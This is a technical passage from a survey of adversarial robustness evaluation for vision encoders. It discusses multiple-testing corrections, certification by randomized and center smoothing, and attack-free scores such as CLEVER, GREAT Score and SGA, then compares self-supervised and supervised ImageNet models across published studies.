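The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 28 tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0018, so the $p$-value of 0.009 in the earlier example is no longer low enough. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest $p$-value with 0.05/28, the next with 0.05/27, and so on, and stops at the first $p$-value above its threshold.

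Testing several budgets or scores also adds comparisons. Comparing every pair of eight encoders at five budgets takes 140 tests. It is better to choose one main score and budget before seeing the results, and to use the rest of the curve only for description. When many encoders are compared, the top score is probably due in part to chance in the choice of test images, so it is likely to fall slightly on new ones. A fresh set of images gives a fairer estimate of the leading encoder's advantage.

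### The error that no interval covers

These intervals describe accuracy under the attacks that the researcher ran, so they don't account for how much those attacks overestimate robustness. In the first paired example, A leads by 3 points, with an interval from 0.8 to 5.2. If the attack overestimated A's robustness by 10 points and B's by 2, B is actually 5 points ahead on these images, which is well outside the interval. Using 100,000 images instead of 1,000 would narrow the interval to about 2.8 to 3.2, but A would still appear to lead.

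## Can a ranking be checked without an attack?

If an attack overestimates one model's robustness more than another's, a method that doesn't search for adversarial examples might reveal it, but more test images or better statistics will not. Certificates prove that no perturbation up to a given size changes a model's output. Attack-free scores only estimate robustness, from the model's outputs and gradients on ordinary images.

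### Randomized smoothing

An exact verifier determines whether any allowed perturbation changes a network's answer. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations, far fewer than a ResNet-50 has. They instead turn the network into a new classifier that is easier to certify.

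Let $f$ be any classifier, such as an encoder with its head. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ chooses most often when we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Suppose $f$ returns "cat" on a share $p > 1/2$ of the noisy copies of $x$. Then $g$ returns "cat" for every image within an $\ell_2$ distance of

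$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The proof considers the worst classifier that is consistent with $p$:

1. An attacker who shifts the image by $\delta$ also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$.
2. Of all classifiers that return "cat" on a share $p$ of the original cloud, the one that does so least often on the shifted cloud has a flat decision boundary at right angles to $\delta$.
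3. That classifier still returns "cat" with probability $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$.
4. This probability is above one half whenever $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, so "cat" remains the most common answer.

The proof assumes nothing about the architecture of $f$, so it covers any encoder and head. But nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so researchers estimate it by sampling. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and pixel values from 0 to 1, the calculation for one image might go as follows:

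1. The researcher classifies 100 noisy copies and finds that "cat" is the most common answer.
2. The researcher classifies 100,000 new noisy copies, and 99,000 of them come out as "cat".
3. Allowing a 0.1% chance of error, $p$ is at least 0.989.
4. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.989)$ is about 2.29, the certified radius is $0.25\times2.29 \approx 0.57$.

If the image does show a cat, it counts towards certified accuracy at every radius up to 0.57. Even if all 100,000 copies had been classified as "cat", the radius would have been only about 0.95. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, using a smoothed classifier with 67% clean accuracy. At a radius of 3.0, they certified 12%, with 44% clean accuracy.

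These radii are small compared with the usual attack budgets. If a perturbation changes all 150,528 values of a standard image by the same amount, its $\ell_2$ length is 388 times that amount. A radius of 0.57 therefore covers $\ell_\infty$ perturbations only up to about 0.4/255, while many of the attacks described so far use 8/255. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work on other noise distributions that certify differently shaped regions, and several negative results about smoothing.

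### What a smoothing certificate leaves open

The certificate applies to $g$, not to $f$. In the example, $f$ gave a different answer on 1% of the noisy copies. All of those copies could lie in a thin slab that begins at a distance of 0.01 from the image and is about 0.006 thick. An attacker could then fool $f$ with a perturbation barely longer than 0.01, although $g$ is certified up to 0.57. A company that releases the original network therefore can't use the certificate as evidence that the network is robust. To benefit from the certificate, it has to run the smoothed classifier, which needs many noisy copies for every prediction.

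Ranking models by their certificates can also put them in the wrong order. Suppose that only movement in one direction matters, and let $t$ be the distance moved from the clean image in that direction. Classifier A returns "cat" when $t < 0.5$, and classifier B returns "cat" when $t$ is between $-0.55$ and $0.55$. With $\sigma = 0.25$:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of noisy copies classified as "cat" | 97.7% | 97.2% |
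| Certified radius | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Smallest perturbation that changes the answer | 0.50 | 0.55 |

A has the larger certificate, but B is more robust, with or without smoothing. Cohen and colleagues prove that no method can certify a larger $\ell_2$ radius from these shares alone. The bound is exact for a flat boundary like A's but too low for B, whose errors lie in two opposite directions, because a single perturbation can't move toward both. Two lower bounds therefore can't prove which model is more robust, and neither can two upper bounds. To prove it, one model's certified accuracy has to exceed the other's accuracy under attack.

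### Certifying an encoder without a head

Center smoothing, which Kumar and Goldstein introduced in 2021, extends the idea to models that output vectors. The smoothed encoder returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the representations of an image's noisy copies. The following argument bounds how far a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ can move that centre:

1. Around the clean image's centre, draw a larger ball that contains slightly more than a share $\Phi(\epsilon/\sigma)$ of the noisy representations. For a perturbation as long as $\sigma$, this is 84%. Call its radius $R$.
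2. By the reasoning behind randomized smoothing, this ball still contains more than half of the representations after the attack.
3. The smallest ball containing half of the attacked representations therefore has a radius of at most $R$. It must also overlap the first ball, because two sets that contain half and more than half of the same representations have some in common.
4. The two centres are therefore at most $2R$ apart.

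Researchers have to estimate these balls from samples, which loosens the bound. Certified distances also depend on the scale of the encoder's output, so Petrov and Kwiatkowska convert them into universal quantiles.

Wang and Liu's RVCL (2022) is a verification method for contrastive models that also needs no labels. It replaces the correct class with a condition from contrastive training, that an image's representation should stay closer to another view of the same image than to an unrelated image. Petrov and Kwiatkowska point out that RVCL is limited to contrastive models. It could therefore help compare SimCLR with MoCo, but it is not designed to compare either with DINO.

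### Certified results for real encoders

Petrov and Kwiatkowska trained a linear probe on noisy images for each encoder and certified the smoothed system on 200 ImageNet photographs, using the noise level and sample sizes from the example above. The table shows their average certified radius over correctly classified images next to the success rate of the impersonation attack after fifty steps. The attack used an ordinary probe without smoothing. The paper gives the radii as percentages, interpreted here as $\ell_2$ distances. MAE and MoCo v3 are transformers, and the others are based on ResNet-50.

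| Encoder | Average certified radius | Impersonation success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AMDIM | 0.683 | 91.0% |
| SimSiam | 0.617 | 80.6% |
| MoCo v2 | 0.563 | 76.4% |
| MoCo variant | 0.547 | 85.6% |
| PixPro | 0.541 | 86.7% |
| SimCLR | 0.540 | 88.6% |
| MAE | 0.428 | 83.9% |
| Supervised ResNet-50 | 0.389 | 89.9% |
| MoCo v3 | 0.132 | 90.2% |

AMDIM has the largest certified radius, but the impersonation attack succeeds against it most often. It also has the highest breakaway risk among the ResNet-50 encoders under the untargeted attack. The other eight encoders rank similarly on both columns, with a correlation of 0.83. Including AMDIM reduces the correlation to 0.28.

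AMDIM's results are compatible because they describe different systems and very different perturbations. The untargeted attack had an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05, which allows an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 19 on a standard image, about twenty times the largest radius certifiable with these settings. The average certified radius leaves out images that the smoothed system gets wrong, so an encoder that is right on only a few easy images could have a high average. Certified accuracy at several radii is therefore a better basis for comparison.

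Adversarial training raised MoCo v2's average radius from 0.563 to between 0.730 and 0.775. All three adversarially trained versions also had higher certified accuracy than the original at every radius. At a radius of 0.935, certified accuracy was three times as high.

That threefold increase was measured near the largest radius the procedure can certify. An image reaches a radius of 0.935 only if at most one of its 100,000 noisy copies gets a different label. With 200 photographs, a threefold increase could also mean 15 images instead of 5. The improvement at every radius is better evidence that adversarial training helped, but it is still a difference between two lower bounds. To prove the ranking, Petrov and Kwiatkowska would have needed to attack the smoothed version of the original MoCo v2 and reduce its accuracy below the certified accuracy of an adversarially trained version.

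Adversarial training raised MoCo v3's average certified radius from 0.132 to between 0.306 and 0.385, but it also made impersonation attacks more successful. The certificates and attacks therefore conflict, and a developer who plans to deploy the ordinary encoder should give more weight to the attacks because they tested that encoder directly.

### CLEVER and gradient masking

CLEVER, introduced in 2018, estimates the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's answer. It divides the classifier's lead for the correct class by the fastest rate at which that lead can shrink nearby:

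$$\hat{r}(x) = \min_{j\neq y}\frac{z_y(x)-z_j(x)}{\max_{x'\text{ near }x}\|\nabla(z_y-z_j)(x')\|_*}$$

The norm in the denominator depends on the threat model. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. In the two-pixel example, the dog's score is 0.08 below the threshold and the gradient is $(2,-3)$, so the estimate is $0.08/5 = 0.016$. This estimate is exact because the score is linear.

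Nobody can check a deep network's gradient at every point near an image, so CLEVER samples some of these points, records the largest gradients, and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the maximum gradient. If the samples miss a small region where the network's score changes quickly, the CLEVER score will be too high. Li and colleagues therefore stress that a CLEVER score is not a certified radius.

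Gradient masking makes this problem much worse. Suppose the two-pixel classifier first rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth. The image $(0.50, 0.36)$ becomes $(0.5, 0.4)$, with a score of $-0.2$, so the answer is still "dog". The gradient is zero at almost every sampled point, so CLEVER's estimate is infinite. But lowering the second pixel from 0.36 to 0.34 changes its rounded value to 0.3 and the score to $+0.1$, so the answer becomes "cat". PGD would also fail on this classifier because of the zero gradient, so agreement between CLEVER and PGD would not show that the classifier is robust.

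### GREAT Score

Li and colleagues' GREAT Score uses no gradients. It takes images from a generative model, which produces synthetic examples of a chosen class $c$, and looks only at the classifier's confidences $f_k$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The score for one image is

$$\sqrt{\pi/2}\,\max\Big\{f_c(x)-\max_{k\neq c} f_k(x),\,0\Big\}$$

and the model's score is the average over many images. If the classifier gives the correct class 0.7 and the next class 0.2, the image scores $1.25\times0.5 \approx 0.63$. Each image needs only one pass through the model, and Li and colleagues measured a speed-up of 800 to 2,000 times over AutoAttack. The method also works on systems that reveal only their confidences, and they used it to test six online services that classify faces by gender.

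Li and colleagues present the score as a certified lower bound on the average smallest $\ell_2$ perturbation. This can't hold for every classifier, because the formula doesn't account for how quickly the confidences change around the image. With a softmax output, multiplying the logits by a large constant pushes the score of every correctly classified image towards 1.25 without moving any decision boundary. If a perturbation of length 0.2 can fool the classifier on each image, the score would be about six times too high. On the 17 CIFAR-10 models that Li and colleagues tested, every score was below the average perturbation that an attack needed, but those results don't prove that the bound holds for other models.

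The dependence on confidence may also affect rankings. One model, labelled "Gowal", came tenth of the 17 on the RobustBench leaderboard but second to last by GREAT Score. Across all 17 models, GREAT Score's correlation with the leaderboard was 0.66. Li and colleagues raised it to 0.90 by calibrating how the confidences were scaled. They ran an attack on the generated images and chose the scaling whose ranking best matched the attack's results, so the calibrated score depends on an attack. The correlation for five ImageNet models was 0.8, which a random order would match or exceed about 7% of the time.

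### Structural Gradient Alignment

Wang and colleagues propose Structural Gradient Alignment (SGA), which measures whether a model is sensitive to changes in the same places where the image has visible structure. They expect a robust model's gradient to follow the outlines of objects, and a fragile model's gradient to be more scattered. The score needs a few unlabelled images, called probes, which don't have to resemble the images used in the task. For each model and probe:

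1. Record the model's own prediction and treat it as the correct answer.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Keep only the sign of each gradient value, optionally set the smallest values to zero, and merge the colour channels into a single greyscale map.
4. Smooth this map and a greyscale copy of the image in the same way, and mark the strongest edges in each.
5. Measure how well the two sets of edges, $A$ and $B$, overlap. One option is the Dice similarity, $2|A\cap B|/(|A|+|B|)$. If each set contains 100 pixels and they share 40, the similarity is 0.4.

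The model's score is the average over the probes. The method has several settings, such as the amount of smoothing and the threshold for an edge, and Wang and colleagues consider 4,608 combinations. The version they call uncalibrated uses the combination that spreads the models' scores out the most. Choosing it this way requires no knowledge of which models are robust.

They tested 38 models in four groups, using ten photographs of faces or places as probes. The main measure was pairwise agreement, the share of model pairs that a score ranks in the same order as a 50-step PGD attack does. Random guessing would give 50%. The table averages the results for the two kinds of probe. "Linearized" is a simpler score related to CLEVER that uses only the gradient at the image itself.

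| Group | SGA | Linearized | CLEVER | GREAT Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 classifiers, $\ell_2$ attack | 96% | 88% | 88% | 43% |
| 14 classifiers, $\ell_\infty$ attack | 87% | 76% | 82% | 48% |
| 7 CLIP-style models, $\ell_\infty$ attack | 78% | 75% | 73% | 60% |
| 5 language models that accept images, $\ell_\infty$ attack | 73% | 59% | 43% | 45% |
| Average | 83.72% | 74% | 72% | 49% |

This is a good result for a method that takes so little compute, but it still puts about one pair in six in the wrong order. The comparison also puts GREAT Score at a disadvantage, because GREAT Score normally uses generated images of the classes in the task. Neither CLEVER nor GREAT Score was designed for language models that give free-form answers, so Wang and colleagues had to adapt both.

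The first group is easier to rank than its size suggests. It contains one ordinary network and twelve adversarially trained ones, which combine three architectures with four training budgets. In the PGD results, every model trained with a larger budget beats every model trained with a smaller one. Sorting the models by training budget and guessing the order within each budget would therefore give about 92% agreement. SGA reaches 96% without using the budgets, but it may mostly be detecting how strongly each model was trained. Two ordinary self-supervised encoders are unlikely to differ this much.

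### Checking attacks against scores that attacks validated

Wang and colleagues describe the PGD rankings as reference orders, not as the truth. This matters when using SGA to check an attack, because the evidence for SGA is that it usually agrees with attacks. If an attack has put two models in the wrong order, a score that repeats the mistake will look better than one that ranks them correctly.

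The circularity matters less where the attack rankings are already reliable. Of the 38 models, 35 use adversarial training, and AutoAttack is nearly as strong as the best known attacks on such models, at least in $\ell_\infty$. SGA's agreement with these rankings is therefore reasonable evidence that it measures something related to robustness for these models. But none of the 38 is a standard SimCLR or DINO encoder, and attacks often bring the accuracy of such encoders too close to zero to provide a reference ranking.

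SGA is least helpful where attacks disagree. For the 14 classifiers in the $\ell_\infty$ group, PGD and AutoAttack ranked only three of the 91 pairs differently. On those pairs, uncalibrated SGA agreed with AutoAttack 99% of the time with faces as probes and 71% with places. When Wang and colleagues instead chose the settings that best matched the PGD ranking, SGA agreed with PGD on 85% of these comparisons with faces and 91% with places. Since the settings can decide the outcome, the score can't show which attack is right.

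Using the full PGD ranking to choose the settings raised average agreement to 97.8%. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of SGA's potential, but it is weak evidence of how well SGA would rank new models. Five models have only 120 possible orders, and a search over 4,608 combinations of settings has many chances to find a matching order.

Investigating a model that PGD and SGA persistently rank differently would be more useful. PGD ranks TeCoA4, a CLIP-style model, first of seven, with 30.4% accuracy under attack, while SGA usually ranks it fifth. If fifth is correct, a stronger attack should reduce TeCoA4's accuracy to below 8.4%, the PGD accuracy of the model that would then rank fourth. If varied and well-tuned attacks leave it near 30%, SGA's ranking of it is probably wrong. SGA also did worse within some groups of transformers than within groups of convolutional networks, and TeCoA4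 is a transformer. The same weakness could distort a comparison between DINO transformers and a SimCLR ResNet.

A less circular validation would use models whose order is known from other evidence. Researchers could include classifiers whose certified accuracy exceeds another model's accuracy under attack, or networks with gradient masking that stronger attacks have already broken. A score that ranked the broken networks low would have detected a weakness that ordinary PGD misses.

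### Screening many models

The main advantage of these scores is their speed. SGA ranked the 14 classifiers in the $\ell_\infty$ group in 18 seconds on one GPU, while AutoAttack took 5.4 hours to test the largest of them on 1,000 images. Wang and colleagues suggest using SGA to choose which models or training checkpoints to attack first. Because one pair in six is ranked in the wrong order, a developer with 200 checkpoints should keep a generous shortlist, perhaps the best 40, and use attacks to make the final choice.

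Scores can also help decide which encoders to attack more thoroughly. If an attack ranks an encoder much higher than SGA or CLEVER does, that encoder is a good candidate for more steps, other losses and an adaptive attack. Any adversarial examples these attacks find are valid evidence, even if the score was unreliable.

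## Are self-supervised models more robust than supervised ones?

Published answers to this question conflict. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) reported in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* that self-supervision helps against adversarial examples, but they added a self-supervised task to ordinary supervised training. In *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022) tested encoders trained without labels and found the contrastive ones easier to attack than supervised ones. Çağatan and colleagues later concluded that self-supervised models are consistently more robust on ImageNet, which they say contradicts Gupta and colleagues. Much of the conflict disappears when we compare the same encoders under the same attack.

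### Thirty-four attacks and one average

Çağatan and colleagues tested seven self-supervised ResNet-50 encoders and a supervised ResNet-50, all pretrained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet images. Five of the self-supervised encoders came with published linear heads. They had to train the heads for Barlow Twins and VICReg themselves, which lowered accuracy by about 2%. The supervised network kept its original head, which had been trained together with its encoder.

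The study used 18 per-image attacks and 16 universal perturbations, counting variants of the same attack separately. The per-image attacks include two versions of FGSM, five of PGD, and several that need no gradients, such as Square Attack. Each model's main score is the unweighted average of its accuracy under all 34 attacks.

In *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy list $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 0.25 and 1 for FGSM and PGD, without units. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, a budget of 1 would let the attacker replace the whole image. The unit is almost certainly 1/255, because Gupta and colleagues ran FGSM at 0.25/255 and 1/255, and their accuracies for two vision transformers that appear in both papers match to two decimal places at both budgets.

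These budgets are tiny. The smaller one is a quarter of a brightness step, so saving the attacked image in an ordinary 8-bit file would round the perturbation away. The common budget of 8/255 is 32 times larger. The CIFAR-10 reversal between SwAV and the supervised encoder, described earlier, also occurred at the smaller budget.

The table shows the averages next to two of the PGD results. BYOL trains one network to predict the output of a slowly updated copy of itself, without pushing the representations of unrelated images apart.

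| Encoder | No attack | Average over 34 attacks | Relative drop | PGD, 0.25/255, 40 steps | PGD, 1/255, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 74.6% | 40.5% | 46% | 42.6% | 0.8% |
| BYOL | 74.6% | 38.9% | 48% | 39.8% | 0.5% |
| VICReg | 71.3% | 37.0% | 48% | 42.6% | 1.2% |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2% | 36.5% | 49% | 42.6% | 1.2% |
| Supervised | 76.1% | 34.5% | 55% | 35.4% | 0.3% |
| DINO | 75.3% | 34.2% | 55% | 25.9% | 0.1% |
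| SwAV | 75.3% | 32.6% | 57% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| SimCLR | 68.9% | 32.1% | 53% | 26.8% | 0.2% |

Four self-supervised encoders have a higher average than the supervised network and three have a lower one, so the advantage is not consistent. The self-supervised encoders compare better on relative drop, where DINO ties with the supervised network and SimCLR is slightly ahead of it, although SimCLR is less accurate both with and without an attack. SwAV is behind on both measures. The more careful claim in the paper's abstract, that self-supervised models are generally more robust, fits four of the seven.

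### What an average over attacks measures

Average accuracy over the 34 attacks estimates how often a model would be right if the attacker picked one at random, but a real attacker would pick one that works. Suppose model A keeps 70% accuracy under one attack and 0% under another, while model B keeps 40% and 20%. A has the higher average, 35% against 30%, but an attacker who can run both attacks can reduce A's accuracy to 0%.

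Many of the 34 attacks are weak. 15 of them leave the supervised network with more than half of its clean accuracy. OnePixel, which changes a single pixel, lowers accuracy only from 76.1% to 73.3%. Seven other attacks leave less than 2%. The average therefore depends heavily on how many weak attacks the researchers included and how well each model resists them.

The small average gap between DINO and the supervised network also depends on counting variants of the same attack separately. DINO is only 0.3 points behind on average because it does worse under per-image attacks (27.3% against 31.4%) but better under universal perturbations (41.9% against 38.0%). Three of the universal perturbations are versions of L4A, a method that targets a network's lower layers, and DINO resists all three much better than the supervised network does. Without them, DINO would average 32.3% and the supervised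 network 35.0%, a gap of 2.7 points.

The strongest attack, EADEN, does not rank the models either. It looks for a small perturbation but has no fixed budget, and it reduces the accuracy of all eight models to 0%, so only the size of the perturbations it needed could have separated them.

Comparing models under the strongest attack at a fixed budget is fairer than comparing their average scores. In every FGSM and PGD test on ImageNet, MoCo v3, BYOL, VICReg and Barlow Twins beat the supervised network, while DINO, SwAV and SimCLR trail it. The same models therefore beat the supervised network under PGD as on average, but the gaps are very different. DINO trails by 9.5 points under PGD at 0.25/255, compared with 0.3 on average. At 1/255, all eight scores are at or below 1.2%, too close to zero to rank the models convincingly.

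### The same encoders under AutoAttack

The PGD results at 0.25/255 show two of the warning signs described earlier. Accuracy is slightly higher after forty steps than after twenty on every model, and PGD lowers accuracy less than single-step FGSM on six of the seven self-supervised encoders. On the supervised network, PGD lowers accuracy by 3.4 points more than FGSM. PGD therefore seems to have worked less well on the self-supervised encoders, which would make them look more robust than they are.

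Çağatan and colleagues list the number of PGD steps but not the step size. A step much larger than the budget could explain both signs, because PGD would keep jumping from one edge of the budget to the other.

FGSM has a similar problem on CIFAR-10. Raising its budget from 0.25/255 to 1/255 lowered the supervised network's accuracy with a linear head from 42.8% to 29.7%, but raised the accuracy of every self-supervised encoder. SwAV's rose from 19.4% to 47.5%. At the larger budget, all seven self-supervised encoders are far more accurate than the supervised network under FGSM, while PGD reduces every model's accuracy to 0.03% or less.

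Gupta and colleagues tested four of the same ResNet-50 models, apparently with the same published weights for the self-supervised ones, and also ran AutoAttack. The table compares the two papers at 0.25/255, where both used 40 steps of PGD.

| Encoder | FGSM, Çağatan and colleagues | FGSM, Gupta and colleagues | PGD, Çağatan and colleagues | PGD, Gupta and colleagues | AutoAttack, Gupta and colleagues |
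|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 39.4% | 39.4% | 39.8% | 32.6% | 17.3% |
| Supervised | 38.8% | 38.2% | 35.4% | 28.2% | 16.2% |
| SwAV | 24.7% | 23.4% | 26.7% | 11.7% | 10.8% |
| SimCLR | 24.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 10.9% | 4.4% |

In both papers, BYOL is the most robust of these models under every attack, followed by the supervised network, with SwAV and SimCLR well behind. The papers draw opposite conclusions mainly because they emphasise different encoders and because one averages over many attacks.

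If the weights are the same, the table also shows that the PGD scores from Çağatan and colleagues overestimate robustness by at least 16 to 22 points. BYOL's lead over the supervised network is 4.4 points under either version of PGD but only 1.2 under AutoAttack. MoCo v3, VICReg and Barlow Twins have larger leads under PGD, but neither paper ran AutoAttack on their ResNet-50 versions, so these results don't show how much of those leads would remain.

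Both papers tested MoCo v3, but Gupta and colleagues used a ViT-B/16 transformer and compared it with a supervised transformer of the same design. Under AutoAttack at 0.25/255, MoCo v3 kept 27.9% accuracy and the supervised transformer kept 47.0%. The most robust encoder in the other paper was the ResNet-50 version of MoCo v3, so the two papers' conclusions are about different networks.

DINO's result with the same transformer depends on the attack and the perturbation budget. DINO is more accurate than the supervised transformer under AutoAttack at 0.25/255 (51.5% vs. 47.0%) but less accurate under PGD at 1/255 (14.1% vs. 27.5%). Either the ranking reverses as the budget grows, or PGD overestimated the supervised transformer's accuracy at 1/255. At 0.25/255, PGD overestimated it by at least 12.6 points, about twice the figure for DINO. Running AutoAttack at 1/255 would help decide which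 explanation is right.

### Barlow Twins and VICReg may be one encoder

Barlow Twins and VICReg, two of the four encoders that beat the supervised network, give suspiciously similar results. In the tests by Çağatan and colleagues, the two encoders differ by 0.06 points in clean accuracy and by at most 0.05 points under 16 of the 18 per-image attacks. Under FGSM at 0.25/255, for example, they score 42.41% and 42.42%.

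Two encoders pretrained separately with different losses are unlikely to agree this closely. More likely, the experiment used the same weights under both names, with a separately trained head for each. The paper does not confirm this, so anyone using the results should first compare the two weight files. If they are identical, three of the independent self-supervised encoders are more robust than the supervised network and three are less robust.

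The gap between Barlow Twins and VICReg in person detection, described earlier, would then also have to be reinterpreted as the result of differences between the detector's training runs or between attack runs. It would show how noisy that comparison is.

### Do contrastive encoders spread images too evenly?

Gupta and colleagues offer an explanation for the weakness of contrastive encoders. SimCLR's loss pushes two images apart even if both show cats. Such pairs are called false negatives. The argument has three steps:

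1. Because every image repels every other, the representations spread almost evenly over a sphere.
2. Each class then covers a wide region, with little space between it and its neighbours.
3. Many images lie close to a class boundary, so a small perturbation can push them across.

A supervised version of the contrastive loss uses labels to pull images of the same class together. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between images of different classes was 1.98 times the average distance within a class for this supervised encoder, compared with 1.19 times for the self-supervised encoder.

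The self-supervised and supervised models have more similar training recipes in the CIFAR experiments than in the ImageNet comparisons. Each ResNet-50 was trained for 1,000 epochs with nearly the same augmentation, and the results are averaged over five runs. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, cross-entropy | 18.6% | 13.6% |
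| Supervised, contrastive | 24.3% | 11.9% |
| Self-supervised, contrastive | 13.7% | 8.7% |

The self-supervised encoder has the lowest accuracy under attack on both datasets, by 3 to 11 points. This is the best evidence in either paper that removing labels, with most other things equal, lowers a contrastive model's accuracy under attack. Part of the gap comes from the encoder's lower clean accuracy, which is 92.7% on CIFAR-10 compared with about 95.5% for the other two.

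The comparison also depends on the perturbation budget. Under FGSM at 8/255, the supervised contrastive model is 12 points ahead of the self-supervised one on CIFAR-10. Another table in the paper shows that PGD and AutoAttack reduce both supervised and self-supervised models to 0% at that budget. Under these attacks, the models differ only at much smaller perturbations.

To test the explanation, Gupta and colleagues changed SimCLR's training so that it stops pushing apart images with very similar representations. The similarity threshold falls from 0.99 to 0.7 during training, as the similarities become more reliable. Accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 rose from 13.7% to 19.3%, which closes about half the gap to the supervised contrastive model. This experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation between spread and fragility, because the architecture and the rest of the training stayed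 the same.

False negatives are a plausible cause of SimCLR's weakness, but whether an encoder uses negative pairs does not predict its rank. MoCo v3 also pushes unrelated images apart, yet its ResNet-50 version has the highest average of the eight. DINO doesn't, and its ResNet-50 version is less robust than the supervised network. Çağatan and colleagues also measured distances within and between classes, on CIFAR-10, and found no meaningful correlation with robustness.

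### Tests that ask a different question

*Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022), by Zhong and colleagues, tests robustness without an attacker. The researchers changed the brightness curve of the images or shuffled their patches or pixels, using one fixed transformation for the whole dataset, and then classified each image by its nearest neighbours in the encoder's output. They credit uniformity rather than blaming it, but because their tests involve no attacker, the results are not a direct reply to Gupta and colleagues.

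Averaged over five datasets, accuracy fell by 40% to 41% for two supervised ResNet-50 models and by 33% to 37% for nine self-supervised ones. Zhong and colleagues then added a term to supervised training that rewards evenly spread representations. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with shuffled patches from 39.7% to 44.3% without lowering it on clean images.

Uniformity can help in these tests and still hurt under attack. An encoder that spreads out images of one class may preserve more detail, which helps when a transformation destroys some of it. But the same spread puts more images near a boundary, where a small change is enough for an attacker who can choose its direction. Zhong and colleagues treat adversarial robustness as a separate concept.

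Even without an attacker, whether self-supervised models are more robust depends on the kind of change and on how the encoder is adapted. *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation* (2022) tested changes such as an object's pose, size and position. With linear heads, supervised models were slightly ahead on average, but the best self-supervised models beat the best supervised ones. After fine-tuning, supervised models were much further ahead on average.

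*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 36 models under six kinds of black-box perturbation and found that DINOv2 withstood geometric masks. Because these perturbations don't use the model's gradient, they don't test the worst case. When Çağatan and colleagues attacked the base-sized DINOv2 with 40 steps of PGD at 1/255, its accuracy fell to 0.7%.

### How much comes from the training recipe

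The supervised and self-supervised ResNet-50 models have the same architecture and pretraining images, but differ in augmentation, training length and how their heads were trained. Çağatan and colleagues also tested several variants of the self-supervised encoders, which show how much such choices can matter. The supervised ResNet-50 averages 34.5% and keeps 35.4% under PGD.

| Encoder | No attack | Average over 34 attacks | PGD, 0.25/255, 40 steps |
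|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v1 | 60.6% | 17.4% | 18.0% |
| MoCo v2 | 67.7% | 32.4% | 24.1% |
| MoCo v3, 100 epochs | 68.9% | 35.7% | 38.1% |
| MoCo v3, 1,000 epochs | 74.6% | 40.5% | 42.6% |
| SwAV, 100 epochs | 72.0% | 28.4% | 19.1% |
| SwAV, 800 epochs | 75.3% | 32.6% | 26.7% |
| BYOL without colour distortion | 63.8% | 28.4% | 25.8% |
| BYOL, standard | 74.6% | 38.9% | 39.8% |

After 1,000 epochs of training, MoCo v3 leads the supervised network by 6.0 points on average, but after 100 epochs it leads by only 1.2. Under FGSM at 1/255, the 100-epoch version scores 7.9%, against 12.2% for the supervised network. Çağatan and colleagues conclude that training length has little effect on robustness, because the relative drop barely changes. But in absolute terms, the longer training adds 4.8 points to MoCo v3's lead, which is as large as most of the gap they set out to explain. Self-supervised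 models usually train for longer than supervised ones, so a fair test would train a supervised network for as long as the self-supervised one.

Without colour distortion in its augmentation, BYOL goes from much more robust than the supervised network to much less robust. Its clean accuracy also falls by almost 11 points, so part of the change is due to a worse encoder. The supervised network's augmentation was never varied, so it is unclear whether BYOL's augmentation would make it more robust.

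The three versions of MoCo differ by 23 points, far more than the supervised network differs from any of the seven main encoders. Çağatan and colleagues credit momentum, a slowly updated copy of the network, for the robustness of MoCo v3 and BYOL. But they write that MoCo v1, the weakest encoder in the table, already used momentum. DINO also uses a slowly updated teacher and does poorly. MoCo v3's prediction head and larger batches are better candidates, but several things changed between versions, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

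Whether MoCo v3 or DINO produces more robust encoders depends on the architecture. With ResNet-50, MoCo v3 beats DINO by 6.4 points on average. With a transformer of similar size, DINO beats MoCo v3 by 13.2 points (41.7% against 28.5%). The ranking also reverses under PGD at 0.25/255.

**Data.** *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation* found that models trained on the larger ImageNet-21k dataset were substantially more robust to natural changes than those trained on standard ImageNet. More data may not help in the same way against attacks. DINOv2's base model was trained, directly or through a larger model, on over 140 million images, about a hundred times as many as DINO. It averages 44.3% over the 34 attacks, compared with 45.2% for a DINO transformer of the same class, although its clean accuracy is 6 points higher.

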